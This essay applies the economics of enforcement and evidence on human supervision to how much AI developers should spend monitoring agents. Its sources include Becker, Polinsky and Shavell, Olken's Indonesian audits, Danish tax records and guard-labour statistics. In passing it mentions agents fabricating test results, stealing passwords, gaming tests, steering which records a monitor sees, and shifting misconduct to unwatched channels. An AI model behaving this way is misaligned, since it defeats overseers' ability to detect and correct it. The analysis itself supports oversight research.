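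**Enforcement that covers many offences.** A police officer at the roadside can notice littering, speeding and running red lights. Polinsky and Shavell call this general enforcement. The officer is about equally likely to detect each of these offences, so society can't reduce detection of littering alone. It has to watch the road often enough to deter the worst offences, for which fines may already be as large as drivers can pay. Fines for lesser offences can then be below that maximum. If the detection probability is 10%, littering that does $50 of harm needs a fine of only $500.

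A monitor that reads an agent's whole transcript is general enforcement, since it can detect both stolen passwords and fabricated test results in one reading. The benefit of that reading is the sum of what it prevents across all kinds of misconduct, so a developer that counted only one kind would tend to monitor too little.

### Why the best policy leaves some harm undeterred

If detection were free, society would set the expected fine equal to the harm. Polinsky and Shavell show that when detection is costly, the best expected fine is lower than the harm. They call the result under-deterrence, because some people commit the act even though they gain less from it than others lose.

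As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people each have one chance to commit an act that does $1,000 of harm. Their gains from it are spread evenly between zero and $2,000, and each can pay a fine of up to $10,000. Each percentage point of detection costs $10,000 a year. If the fine is $10,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine is $1,000, so only people whose gain exceeds the $1,000 harm commit the act.

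Lowering the detection probability to 8% saves $20,000. The expected fine falls to $800, so another 100 people commit the act. They do $100,000 of harm but gain $90,000, for a net loss of $10,000. That is less than the saving, so the cut is worth making. Lowering detection from 8% to 6% would save another $20,000, but the next 100 people gain less, and the net loss from their acts is $30,000. That is more than the saving, so the best detection probability in this example is 8%.

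The answer changes in an unexpected way if people can pay less or more:

| Largest payable fine | Detection needed for an expected fine of $1,000 | Best detection | Expected fine at best detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 5% | 4.5% | $900 |
| $10,000 | 10% | 8% | $800 |
| $5,000 | 20% | 12% | $600 |
| $2,500 | 40% | 8% | $200 |
| $1,250 | 80% | 0% | $0 |

A smaller fine at first calls for more detection. But as the fine shrinks, each percentage point of detection deters fewer people, and eventually detection isn't worth its cost. If the largest payable fine is $1,250, it takes 80% detection to deter everyone whose gain is less than the harm. That would cost $800,000 to prevent a net loss of $250,000, and no lower level of detection would pay for itself either.

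These results count the offenders' gains as benefits to society. If we leave the gains out, as Stigler would for serious crimes, the best detection probability with a $10,000 fine rises from 8% to 20%, which is enough to deter all 1,000 people. With a $2,500 fine, it rises from 8% to 80%. We usually have little reason to count what an AI agent gains by, say, cheating on a test, so the higher figures are the better guide for much AI misconduct, if sanctions deter the agent or its owner at all.

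### Fixed and variable enforcement costs

*Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) divides enforcement costs into two types. Fixed costs don't depend on how many people break the law. For example, a pollution agency has to test a lake's water whether or not anyone has polluted it. Variable costs, such as the cost of prosecuting polluters, rise with the number of offenders.

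An offender should pay for the variable costs but not for the fixed ones, because only the variable costs are a result of the offence. If it costs k to impose a fine, the best fine is

f = h/p + k

For a polluter who does $10,000 of harm, with a 50% chance of detection and a $3,000 cost of imposing the fine, the fine is $20,000 + $3,000 = $23,000. The expected fine is $11,500, which equals the $10,000 harm plus the $1,500 expected cost of imposing the fine.

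If detecting an offence or processing an offender is expensive enough, the best policy is no enforcement. Cheaper detection can make some enforcement worthwhile, but after that, further improvements in technology can either raise or lower the best detection probability. Even if detection were free, it might be best to miss some offenders, because each one caught would add to the cost of imposing fines.

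OpenAI's tiered monitoring has both fixed and variable costs. The probes use compute even if no agent ever misbehaves, so their cost is fixed in Polinsky and Shavell's sense. Investigations and staff time are mostly variable costs, but false alarms add to them too. A developer with very well-behaved agents could still spend heavily on investigations if its first check flagged a lot of harmless work.

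Encouraging offenders to report themselves can reduce the variable costs. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell's 2005 survey, an offender has a 10% chance of paying a $1,000 fine, so the expected fine is $100. If the fine for self-reporting is $99, risk-neutral offenders will report themselves, and deterrence hardly changes. The authorities no longer have to find out who was responsible, and they may learn about harm, such as a toxic leak, in time to contain it. They can't stop looking for offenders, though, because the 10% chance of detection is the reason to report.

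### What this means for the monitoring share

If the available sanction is half as strong, a developer has to double its detection probability to keep deterrence constant. Monitoring may have to increase by much more, because detection usually has diminishing returns. On the invented detection curve from the earlier spending example, detecting 10% of misconduct requires an overhead of about 0.5%, while detecting 80% requires about 8%. If monitors examine all the work, these overheads correspond to monitoring shares of 0.5% and 7.4%. A developer that can impose only one-eighth of the sanction therefore needs about 15 times as much monitoring for the same deterrence.

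Sanctions and detection are substitutes in this way only when the amount of harm stays the same. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended more severe punishment when punishment was less certain. Becker points out that this is correct if society can't change the certainty. If society can change both certainty and severity, more harmful offences usually call for more detection as well as more severe punishment. A developer whose agents become more dangerous will therefore usually need more detection as well as stronger sanctions.

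The theory also gives no standard ratio of enforcement spending to harm. Stigler gives the example of the US Secret Service, which reported that counterfeit money cost the public about $1.66 million in fiscal 1967. Perhaps half of its $17 million budget went on suppressing counterfeiting, or about $5 for every dollar of losses. This ratio doesn't show that the spending was wasteful, because losses could have been far larger without it. Stigler would judge the budget by the losses its last dollar prevented. Similarly, a low rate of misconduct among monitored agents is poor evidence that a developer is monitoring too much.

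Deterrence also depends on how likely potential wrongdoers think they are to be caught. Polinsky and Shavell consider a case where the probability of detection rises from 10% to 15%, but people take at least a year to notice. During that time, the extra spending on detection may deter hardly anyone, although it still catches more offenders.

The amount of detection needed to deter misconduct may be far too little to stop misconduct that happens anyway. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models countries that agree to restrain their AI development but may be tempted to make a secret advance. In its example, a 32% chance of detection within 12 months is enough to make cheating no more attractive than cooperation. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of success. By the paper's formula, reducing that chance to 5% would require a detection rate almost eight times as high.

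This difference could matter a great deal for AI agents, because sanctions may not deter them. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), most of the agents that received sanctions went on to commit another crime. If neither an agent nor its owner responds to sanctions, monitoring can reduce harm only by catching misconduct in time to prevent it. The right detection probability then depends on how much harm monitors can prevent this way, and dividing the harm by the largest available fine no longer gives a useful answer.

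## What happened when people were watched more closely?

In the economists' models, people break rules less often when detection becomes more likely. The size of this effect is hard to measure because cities with more crime tend to hire more police, which can make it look as if police cause crime. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly chose whom to watch more closely. In most of them, extra monitoring reduced misconduct, but by much less than one might expect from the increase in monitoring.

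### Auditing every village road

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with government money. The average project cost about $8,900, more than a typical village's annual budget. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of being audited by the central government. Olken randomly chose some groups of neighbouring villages, 283 villages in all, and told them before building began that their projects were certain to be audited.

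Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. His engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Missing spending is the difference between what a village said it had spent and what the engineers estimated the road had cost. Some sand always blows off the truck, so Olken also built four short test roads, where he knew nobody had stolen anything, and used them to correct the estimates for such losses.

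Missing spending was 27.7% in the villages without the extra audits and 19.2% in the villages with them, a fall of about 30% for a 25-fold increase in audit coverage. The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a plausible fall of anywhere from about zero to 17 percentage points, and one of Olken's alternative calculations gives only 4.8 points. When he includes smaller structures such as culverts, all his methods give a fall of about 9 points.

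Almost all of this effect was deterrence. The engineers took their measurements before the main round of audits, so the measurements could not reflect any money those audits recovered. Auditors had visited one village in each audited subdistrict during construction to show that the threat was real, but missing spending was not significantly lower there than in the other villages that expected an audit. If the officials had not cared about audits, the measured effect would probably have been close to zero.

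An audit cost about $335, or 3.8% of the average project. That is similar to a monitoring overhead of about 4%, though in money instead of compute. Each audit reduced theft by an estimated $468 per village, or $1.40 for each dollar spent. Olken's fuller calculation includes the longer life of a road built with more material, the villagers' time and the economic cost of raising taxes. It gives a net benefit of about $245 per village, even though it counts what officials lost by stealing less as a cost to society. Without that cost, the net benefit is about $713.

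These averages don't show that auditing every village was the best policy. The cost rises roughly in line with the number of audits, and Olken suggests that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might have achieved most of the benefit. His experiment compared only 4% with 100%, so it can't show whether he is right.

### Why certain audits left so much money missing

An audit can miss wrongdoing even when it is certain to take place. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages they visited, but most of the problems were procedural. Half the villages had not kept their daily spending ledger properly, 38% had not followed the rules for buying materials, and 17% lacked enough receipts. These findings were suspicious, but they were rarely if ever enough evidence to prosecute anyone.

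The auditors' reports did contain information about missing spending. When Olken compared villages in the same area, those that scored one standard deviation better on the auditors' paperwork checklist had 5.5 percentage points less missing spending. The auditors' scores for physical construction had no clear relationship with missing spending. Similarly, an AI monitor's suspicion scores could be higher, on average, for transcripts that contain misconduct, without giving staff enough evidence to act on any one transcript.

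The penalties were also weak. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, so they mainly risked public embarrassment, having to return the money, or losing an election. Where the village head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that audits brought missing spending down to about 6%. He didn't assign election dates at random, so those villages may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that audits work better when officials have more to lose from being exposed.

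This is consistent with Becker's prediction that severe punishment can replace detection, because both follow from the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of detection. Raising that probability by ten percentage points adds $100 to the expected fine if the fine is $1,000, and $1,000 if the fine is $10,000. If sanctions are close to zero, even a large increase in detection deters almost nobody.

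### Certainty and severity

Evidence from criminology favours better detection over harsher punishment as a remedy for weak audits. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Nagin finds little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters enough crime to justify the cost. If a city halved the chance of detection and doubled the punishment, offenders would probably commit more crimes, contrary to the simplest version of Becker's model.

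The evidence that certainty of punishment deters people is mostly about the chance of being caught, and much less about the chance of conviction or prison afterwards. But an arrest can itself mean a night in a cell, a lost job and the family finding out, so the research doesn't show that detection deters people when it has no consequences.

Chalfin and McCrary's *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (2018) uses data on medium and large American cities from 1960 to 2010, and corrects for errors in the records of how many officers each city had. It estimates that a 10% increase in police reduces violent crime by about 3.4%, murder by 6.7% and property crime by 1.7%. These effects are small in percentage terms, but serious crimes do so much harm that the paper concludes American cities have too few police.

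*Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) estimates that American cities prevent one homicide for every 10 to 17 officers they add. Larger forces made fewer arrests for serious crimes, which suggests that the extra officers prevented crime mainly through deterrence rather than by locking up more offenders. Larger forces also made more arrests for minor offences, disproportionately of Black people. Some of the extra monitoring therefore went to offences much less harmful than the ones that justified hiring the officers.

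### People who don't respond

The average effect of monitoring can hide large differences between people. Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor tested this in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), an experiment at an American telephone fundraising company. Employees earned more for getting more pledges, so they had a reason to report pledges that nobody had made. The company called back some of the supposed donors to check. For the experiment, it varied how many of the pledges that failed this check it reported to managers, so that checking appeared stricter at some times than at others.

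Many employees cheated more when checking seemed lax, as economists would predict, but a substantial proportion did not change their behaviour. Those who cheated more tended to think the company treated its staff unfairly. Extra monitoring could prevent little misconduct among the others, but a company that can't tell the two groups apart has to pay to monitor both.

We can't apply these proportions to AI agents. Employees differ in their characters and grievances, but a developer may run thousands of copies of one model. Those copies could respond to monitoring in much the same way, so for a given model and kind of task, monitoring might affect nearly all of them or almost none.

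### When control reduces effort

Monitoring can also make people less willing to do good work. In an experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006), one participant, the agent, chose how much to do for another, the principal, at the agent's own expense. The principal could first impose a minimum. Most agents did less when the principal imposed one, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust.

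Kosfeld and Falk found that stricter control did not move the principal's earnings steadily in one direction. In an invented example, seven of ten people give 30 units each without control and three give nothing, for a total of 210. If everyone gives exactly the minimum the principal imposes, a minimum of 5 lowers the total to 50, while a minimum of 25 raises it to 250. Weak control is worse than no control in this case because it offends the generous people and gets very little from the selfish ones.

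Later evidence suggests the problem is smaller. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the original experiment's low and medium levels of control four times, with a total of 476 participants. They again found some hidden costs, but these were usually too small to undo the benefit of control, and their results largely conflicted with the original study's.

The experiment is also an imperfect model of monitoring. The principal restricted what the agent could choose, which is closer to putting an AI agent in a sandbox than to reading its transcript. The loss of effort also comes from a human motive, resentment at being distrusted. A language model might have learned to imitate that reaction from human writing, but a developer would have to test whether it had. The experiments on people don't justify deducting a fixed amount from the benefits of monitoring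 AI.

### Monitors with a reason to look

Olken also tried to get more villagers to monitor the road projects. In about a third of the villages, chosen at random, his team gave out 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where the project team had to explain its spending. In another third, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form, and staff read out a summary of the answers at the meeting. Invitations alone raised attendance by about 15 people, or 40%. The chance that people at a meeting discussed a possible case of corruption rose by 2.7 percentage points.

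Missing spending changed very little overall, as Olken's basic estimates show:

| Change in missing spending, in percentage points | Certain audit | Invitations | Invitations and comment forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main items in the road | −8.5 | −2.1 | −2.2 |
| Materials | −7.8 | +1.4 | −2.8 |
| Unskilled labour | −7.7 | −18.7 | −9.9 |

Many of these figures are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The strongest results are that total missing spending fell after audits and missing wages fell after invitations. Materials accounted for about 70% of road spending, so protecting wages did little to reduce total missing spending.

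Villagers seem to have suspected the corruption in materials but let it pass. In related work, Olken found that their suspicions of corruption were linked to inflated material prices but not to missing wages. His explanation is that a worker who exposed wage theft might be paid what the project owed him, while a villager who exposed missing gravel would share the benefit of a better road with everybody else. The effect on wages was also smaller where more workers came from outside the village and couldn't attend the meetings.

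The comment forms worked only when the village elite didn't control who got them. When schools handed them out, missing spending fell by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the calculation. When neighbourhood heads handed them out, there was no measurable improvement, and the comments were more favourable to the project. The number of people watching was therefore a poor measure of how much monitoring took place.

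AI monitors don't need a share of recovered wages, so this free-rider problem depends on human motives. The neighbourhood heads created an information problem, because they influenced which villagers' opinions reached the meeting. An AI monitor would face a similar problem if the agent it was examining could choose which records the monitor received.

### Where the misconduct went

The auditors in Olken's main experiment checked the accounts and inspected the road, but they didn't ask who had been given jobs. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project in audited villages than in other villages. For relatives of the project's head, the difference was 14 points. These are large increases, since only about 30% of surveyed households had paid work on the road.

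Olken considers the evidence for favouritism suggestive but not conclusive. A nervous project head might have hired relatives for an innocent reason, trusting them to build the road well. If so, we might expect audits to have also helped other people with strong social ties get jobs, but Olken found no clear sign of this. Relatives of officials were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled work.

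If hiring relatives was favouritism, the audits reduced total corruption by less than the 8.5-point fall implies. The engineers' measure misses this kind of corruption because a relative who does the work leaves no gap in the accounts. We can't tell how much it offset the fall. But giving a relative a job is probably less harmful than stealing materials, and the audited villages did get more road for their money.

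This kind of displacement requires someone who still wants the forbidden gain and looks for another way to get it. An AI agent trying to get a high score could do the same, whether or not it has anything like human greed. A developer that measures only the misconduct its monitors look for will tend to overestimate how much they reduce misconduct overall. Olken could see the change in hiring because he also ran a household survey separate from the audits.

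### Records kept by somebody else

The most complete compliance in any of these studies came from a system that needs very few inspectors. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

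The first round of audits showed that evasion was close to zero for income that a third party reports to the tax authority, as an employer does with wages, but substantial for income that taxpayers reported themselves. Most Danish income is reported by third parties, so evasion was modest overall.

Both the earlier audits and the threatening letters significantly affected how much self-reported income people declared. Neither had any effect on income reported by third parties, where there was almost no evasion left to deter. The usefulness of an extra audit therefore depended on what the authority already knew. The study also found that higher tax rates led people to evade more on self-reported income, but this effect was small compared with the legal ways they responded.

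The experiment randomised who received audits and letters, but not which kind of income people had. People with a lot of self-reported income, such as small business owners, may differ from employees in their willingness to cheat. Kleven and colleagues can still explain all their results with the standard model of a rational tax evader, once they add the distinction between the two kinds of income. On this account, the Danes were honest about their wages mainly because lying would not have worked.

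Threatening letters work only on people who mind being audited, but an employer's report is useful even when the taxpayer doesn't mind, because the tax authority can use the employer's figure instead. So third-party reporting is the result most likely to carry over to AI. The equivalent would be a record that the agent doesn't write and can't change, such as a bank's list of payments or the output of a test run on a separate machine. If an agent claims that its code passed a test, a simple program can check the claim against the record, using far less compute than a language model would need to read the transcript.

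Records also have limits. A list of payments shows that an agent sent money, but may not show whether anybody authorised it. The third party also has to be independent. The Indonesian road projects had receipts from suppliers, but Olken describes how suppliers could overstate how much material they had delivered and share the difference with officials.

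## How much human labour goes into supervision and guarding?

*Guard Labor* (Bowles and Jayadev, 2004) classes 26.1% of the US labour force in 2002 as guard labour, meaning work that enforces rules and protects property instead of producing goods. Counting only guards, police, soldiers and arms makers gives about 3%. Supervisors in ordinary workplaces make up most of the difference, so the answer depends mainly on whether supervisors count as guards.

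### Who counts as guard labour

In Bowles and Jayadev's model of a firm, an employer can't write an enforceable contract that specifies how hard someone will work. It hires supervisors to notice slacking, and pays workers more than they could get elsewhere so that losing the job would leave them worse off. Losing a job is worse when other jobs are scarce, so Bowles and Jayadev count unemployed people as guard labour, even though they do no guarding. They include prisoners for a similar reason, as part of the system that deters theft. The other groups are police, private guards, court and prison staff, soldiers, civilian defence employees and makers of military equipment.

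Supervisors are the hardest group to measure, because a reasonable change of definition can nearly double their number. Bowles and Jayadev used a government dictionary of occupations to pick out supervisory jobs that deal mainly with people, and found that supervisors made up 11.7% of the US labour force in 1979. In a survey from about the same time, 19.7% of people said they directed the tasks of more than one subordinate, 15.4% said they could get subordinates rewarded or punished, and 10.6% said both.

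The US series looks like this, as a percentage of the labour force, with the middle column found by subtraction:

| Year | Supervisors | All other guard labour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| 1929 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| 1948 | 9.8 | 9.1 | 18.9 |
| 1966 | 9.9 | 11.0 | 20.9 |
| 1979 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 23.4 |
| 1989 | 13.2 | 11.7 | 24.9 |
| 2002 | 15.7 | 10.4 | 26.1 |

The total more than quadrupled, and supervisors account for about three-quarters of the increase. But more than half of the growth in supervisors falls between 1929 and 1948, when the source of the estimates changes. The 1890 and 1929 figures come from the census category of managers and administrators, and the 1948 figure comes from the dictionary. Bowles and Jayadev report that the two sources agree closely in later years, but the change of source probably still explains part of the sevenfold rise over those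 19 years.

The growth since 1948 is easier to believe. Supervisors rose from 9.8% to 15.7%, while the other categories combined barely grew, because a shrinking military offset the growing numbers of prisoners and guards. *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States* (Petach and Wilson, 2024) finds a similar trend, from 19.5% of the labour force in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017. It defines guard labour as "occupations devoted to labor extraction", meaning getting effort out of workers.

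According to Quartz's *Is US inequality shown by the number of people...*, Bowles and Jayadev's narrow total for 2011 was 5.2 million Americans who worked in protective services, served in the armed forces or produced weapons. It leaves out supervisors, prisoners and the unemployed. Quartz objects that protective services include firefighters and animal-control officers, and that private security guards are only about a third of the category. The objection is sound, but it has little effect on the broad total, because protective services are a small part of it. In the third quarter of 2026, protective services employed 3.2 million people, or 2.0% of everyone at work, while management occupations employed 21.2 million, or 13.0%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*.

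### Does inequality cause guard labour?

Guard labour varies widely between rich countries, from about a tenth of the labour force in Switzerland to more than a fifth in Britain and the United States. These figures cover only supervisors, the unemployed, soldiers and prisoners, because Bowles and Jayadev had no comparable data on police and private guards abroad. Supervisors alone make up 4.4% of the labour force in Sweden and about three times that share in the United States.

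Countries with more unequal incomes tend to have more guard labour. The correlation is 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. According to RealClearPolicy's *A Hidden Cost of the War on Drugs* (2017), Bowles favours the explanation that inequality breeds distrust, which makes it harder for firms to rely on employees, so they spend more on supervision and protection.

This high correlation is based on only eight countries. Four are English-speaking, with high inequality and many supervisors, and the other four are the Netherlands and three Nordic countries, with low inequality and few supervisors. Anything else that separates these two groups, such as the strength of unions or the habit of calling people managers, would also be correlated with guard labour. The US figure for supervisors also comes from a different survey than the others. Bowles and Jayadev don't claim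 to have shown a cause and write that the patterns "suggest questions, not answers", though they say that adding more rich countries doesn't change the basic result.

Petach and Wilson avoid some of these problems by comparing local labour markets within the United States. They also find more guard labour where household incomes are more unequal, and less where more workers belong to unions. But they find that increasing the share of supervisors lowers everybody else's wages. If that is right, supervision could be raising inequality, as well as inequality leading to more supervision.

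The war on drugs could be a third factor driving guard labour. *Inequality and guard labor, or prohibition and guard labor?* proposes that the drug war weakened institutions and trust, which forced businesses to spend more on supervising workers and protecting themselves. The paper presents this as an addition to Bowles's explanation, since both could be true.

The type of work doesn't explain all the variation either. In surveys of 626 manufacturing firms in five African countries, Zambian firms had two and a half times as many supervisors per employee as Ghanaian firms, after Bowles and Jayadev adjusted for industry. Some of the gap between countries may also be due to unpaid monitoring, which doesn't appear in the statistics. Bowles and Jayadev suggest that an American kept awake by a party is more likely to call the police, while a Swiss person might call the neighbour.

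### What supervisors do all day

The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib (2007), objects that supervisors add value. If they merely took the output of productive workers, a firm could make more money by supervising less, and workers could do better by quitting to work for themselves. Kling prefers the approach of the economic historian Douglass North, who worked with John Wallis on measuring transaction costs. North estimated that about half of US output is "transaction processing", but he saw this work, including supervision, as making property rights and trade possible.

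Part of Kling's objection doesn't apply to Bowles and Jayadev's model, in which supervision increases output because people work harder when someone may notice that they aren't working. A firm that dismissed its supervisors would lose money. Bowles and Jayadev also say that "unproductive" doesn't mean unnecessary. Many workers can't quit to work for themselves because they can't afford the equipment, though some who can afford it do work for themselves. Before American trucking companies could track their drivers, for example, drivers who owned their trucks competed successfully on routes where a company driver had the most to gain from speeding or taking long breaks.

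Kling's point about how supervisors spend their time is stronger. Bowles and Jayadev themselves acknowledge that foremen solve technical problems as well as watch people. Supervisors also coach and mentor, and Fortune (2026) reports that these tasks suffer first when a boss has 12 people to look after instead of six. If a monitoring share is supposed to measure the search for misconduct, counting every supervisor as a full-time monitor makes it far too high.

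*Supervision and Work Content* (Cieplinski, 2018) measured supervision by the tasks people do instead of by their job titles. It used a US government database that records how often people in each occupation perform particular tasks, and classed 55 activities as supervisory, such as evaluating employees, inspecting finished work and warning people about broken rules. Of 467 occupations, 210 involved some supervision. In those 210, supervision made up about 7% of the work on average, and it was less than half of the work in every one. Across all full-time private-sector workers in the sample, it made up about 3% of the work.

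That 3% is a share of the times people perform tasks, not of the hours they work, so a two-minute check counts as much as a two-hour performance review. The list also includes activities that have little to do with catching misconduct, such as coordinating recruitment. Still, the figure is much more like a share of compute than the number of people called managers is.

Cieplinski also found more supervision in industries whose employees do more analysis, creative thinking and other non-routine work, apparently because this work is harder to check. Yet these industries had fewer people in supervisory occupations per employee, so counting those people would have given the wrong answer about where supervision was most frequent.

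### Span of control

A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them. It almost exactly determines what fraction of an organisation's people are managers.

Suppose every manager has s direct reports. Everybody in the organisation except the person at the top has exactly one boss. If the organisation has N people, M of them managers, then

N − 1 = s × M

so in a large organisation

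M / N ≈ 1 / s

With eight reports per manager, managers make up about one-eighth of all staff, whatever the number of layers. For example, 4,096 workers need 512 first-line managers, who need 64 managers above them, then 8, then 1. That makes 585 managers in a staff of 4,681, or 12.5%. Only 73 of them, or 1.6% of the staff, manage other managers, so most of the supervisory labour is in the bottom layer.

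This 12.5% corresponds to a monitoring share. Monitoring overhead corresponds to the number of managers per worker, which is 1 / (s − 1), or one-seventh here. Managers usually earn more than the people they manage, so their share of the wage bill is higher than their share of the staff. If they earned one and a half times as much, their share of the wage bill would be 17.6%.

Actual spans vary widely. *Span of Control*, Harter's analysis for the polling company Gallup, reports that American managers had an average of 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 the year before. A few very large teams pulled up the average, and the median was only five or six. Thirteen per cent of managers had 25 or more reports, while 37% had fewer than five. The average is the right number for the formula, and it implies that managers are about 8.3% of staff.

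Nearly all of these managers also do ordinary work. A store supervisor may stock shelves, for instance, and a research director may work on the team's projects. According to Harter, the median manager spends 40% of their time on such work. If the average were also 40%, only about 5% of all working time would go into managing people.

Official employment figures give another estimate. Private employers had 133.5 million employees in January 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Total Private*. The bureau's *Production and Nonsupervisory Employees, Total Private* counts 108.7 million of them, which leaves 24.8 million, or 18.5% of the total. This estimate leaves out working supervisors, whom the bureau counts with the people they supervise, but it may include some specialists who supervise nobody.

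Together, the US estimates cover a sixfold range:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Private employees outside the nonsupervisory group, January 2026 | 18.5% |
| Bowles and Jayadev's supervisors, 2002 | 15.7% |
| Management occupations, third quarter of 2026 | 13.0% |
| Managers, implied by Gallup's average span for 2025 | 8.3% |
| Working time spent managing, implied by Gallup's figures | About 5% |
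| Supervisory tasks as a share of all tasks (Cieplinski) | About 3% |

The higher estimates come from counting people by their position in the organisation, and the lower ones from asking what they do. The table probably contains a human precedent for whatever monitoring share a reader prefers, so it is better not to rely on any single row.

### Losing control between layers

Extra layers add few managers, but they can weaken control from the top. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that firms lose control as they grow, because each layer passes on the intentions of the one above imperfectly. Suppose each layer achieves 90% of what the layer above it wants. The organisation with 4,096 workers has four steps from top to bottom, so the workers carry out 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of what the person at the top intended.

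A wider span of 16 reports per manager removes a layer, so the same workers need only 273 managers and three steps. If each step still achieved 90%, about 73% of the original intention would reach the bottom. A manager with 16 reports has less time for each one, but the flatter organisation keeps at least as much control as the taller one if each step achieves at least about 87%, and it has 312 fewer managers to pay. A firm with more supervisors can therefore have less control than a firm with fewer.

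According to Cieplinski, Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz showed in 1978 that Williamson's argument holds only if employees know when someone is monitoring them. If a check could come at any time, employees have a reason to work properly all the time, and the losses needn't build up from layer to layer.

AI monitoring can also avoid some of this loss because it doesn't have to follow the chain of command. A director usually hears about the shop floor through several managers, each of whom summarises what the last one reported. A monitor can read any agent's transcript directly, however many agents stand between that agent and the person who set the task. The loss would return if one model summarised transcripts for another, which then condensed those summaries for a person.

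### Paying more instead of watching more

Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 how higher pay can replace monitoring. In their model, the penalty for slacking is dismissal. If a worker can easily find an equally good job, the threat of dismissal won't deter slacking, however closely the employer monitors. An employer can make the threat effective by paying more than the going rate. Economists call this higher pay an efficiency wage.

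The condition is the same as the one for a fine. A worker who would gain g from slacking, and whom supervisors would catch with probability p, puts in the effort if

p × (value of the job − value of the next best option) ≥ g

Suppose slacking for a month is worth $500 to a worker. If supervisors catch 10% of slackers in that time, the job has to be worth at least $5,000 more than the worker's alternative to deter slacking. If they catch only 5%, the difference has to be at least $10,000. In Bowles and Jayadev's model, the employer chooses the cheapest combination of pay and monitoring, spending on both until the last dollar on each buys the same amount of effort.

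The cheapest mix of pay and supervision for an employer isn't the best one for society. Higher pay transfers money from the employer to the worker, while supervision uses time that could go to other work. Bowles and Jayadev conclude that firms monitor too much and pay too little, because a dollar spent on either is the same cost to the firm. The argument resembles Becker's case for fines, which are also transfers. But in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, higher pay has a social cost too, because firms hire fewer people when they all raise wages. Workers fear dismissal because of the resulting unemployment.

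Evidence that firms pay workers more so that they can supervise them less is mixed. Cieplinski's review of earlier research describes three single-industry studies, of hospitals, fast food and petrochemicals, that all found this pattern. In fast food, for example, workers earned more in company-owned restaurants than in franchises, where the owner has a stronger personal reason to watch the staff. Comparisons across industries gave conflicting results. In Cieplinski's own data on about 72,000 workers, industries with more supervision did not pay less, and there was weak evidence that they paid more to workers who supervised nobody. A likely reason is that complicated work is both better paid and harder to check. If so, among firms that do the same work, those that pay more could still need less supervision.

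Equipment can replace supervisors too. In the 1980s, American trucking companies installed recorders that logged a truck's speed and idle time. Drivers whose trucks had the recorders drove more slowly, and companies won business from drivers who owned their trucks. The companies could read the data only after the trip, so the recorders didn't help dispatchers direct the drivers. Bowles and Jayadev cite this as a clear case of technology used for monitoring, but their measure of guard labour doesn't include the workers who made the recorders.

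### East Germany's security service

East Germany is the usual example of a state that watched its people to an extreme degree. In 1989 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff for some 16.4 million people, or one for every 180 inhabitants. Estimates of its unofficial informers in that year range from about 173,000 to 189,000, or roughly one for every 90 inhabitants. Staff and informers together made up about 1.6% to 1.7% of the population.

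This share is surprisingly small beside the 13% of employed Americans in management occupations, but the Stasi did a different job from managers. A manager deals with the ordinary work of a few people every day. The Stasi looked for political opposition, which most people weren't engaged in at any given time, and informers let it concentrate its full-time staff on the people they reported. In the terms used for AI monitoring, it had wide coverage at low average intensity, with very high intensity in selected cases. It was also only part of East Germany's guard labour, which included the ordinary police, the army, the border troops and supervisors in every factory.

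The number of staff is an even worse measure of the harm the Stasi did. People lost careers and went to prison because of what informers reported, and many others kept quiet because anyone they knew might be an informer. All this watching didn't save the government, which fell within months of the Stasi reaching roughly its largest size. It may have helped the regime last for 40 years, but the collapse shows that an organisation can collect a great deal of information about a problem without being able to solve it.

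### What human shares can tell us about AI

All these figures describe what firms and governments did, which is weak evidence of what was best. Competition gives firms some reason to avoid paying for useless supervisors, so the number they employ is partly a guide to how many are useful. But firms choose the amount of supervision that suits their owners, and the Stasi served the ruling party, so these amounts were not necessarily best for everyone else.

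OpenAI's reported overhead of roughly 20% matches that of a hierarchy in which each manager has six reports, which is close to Gallup's median. The match isn't evidence that OpenAI has found the right level, because managers also plan, hire, coach and often do a good deal of ordinary work, while the monitor's compute goes into looking for misconduct. The 3% from Cieplinski's task data is a closer comparison, but it reflects people who mostly don't want to do anything terrible and who couldn't do much harm in a few hours if they tried.

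A human supervisor also usually earns more than the people being supervised and can watch only a few of them. An AI monitor can be smaller and cheaper to run than the agent it examines, and a developer can run as many copies as it has chips for. It may therefore be worth checking far more of the work than any human manager could, and this would not necessarily take a larger share of the budget.

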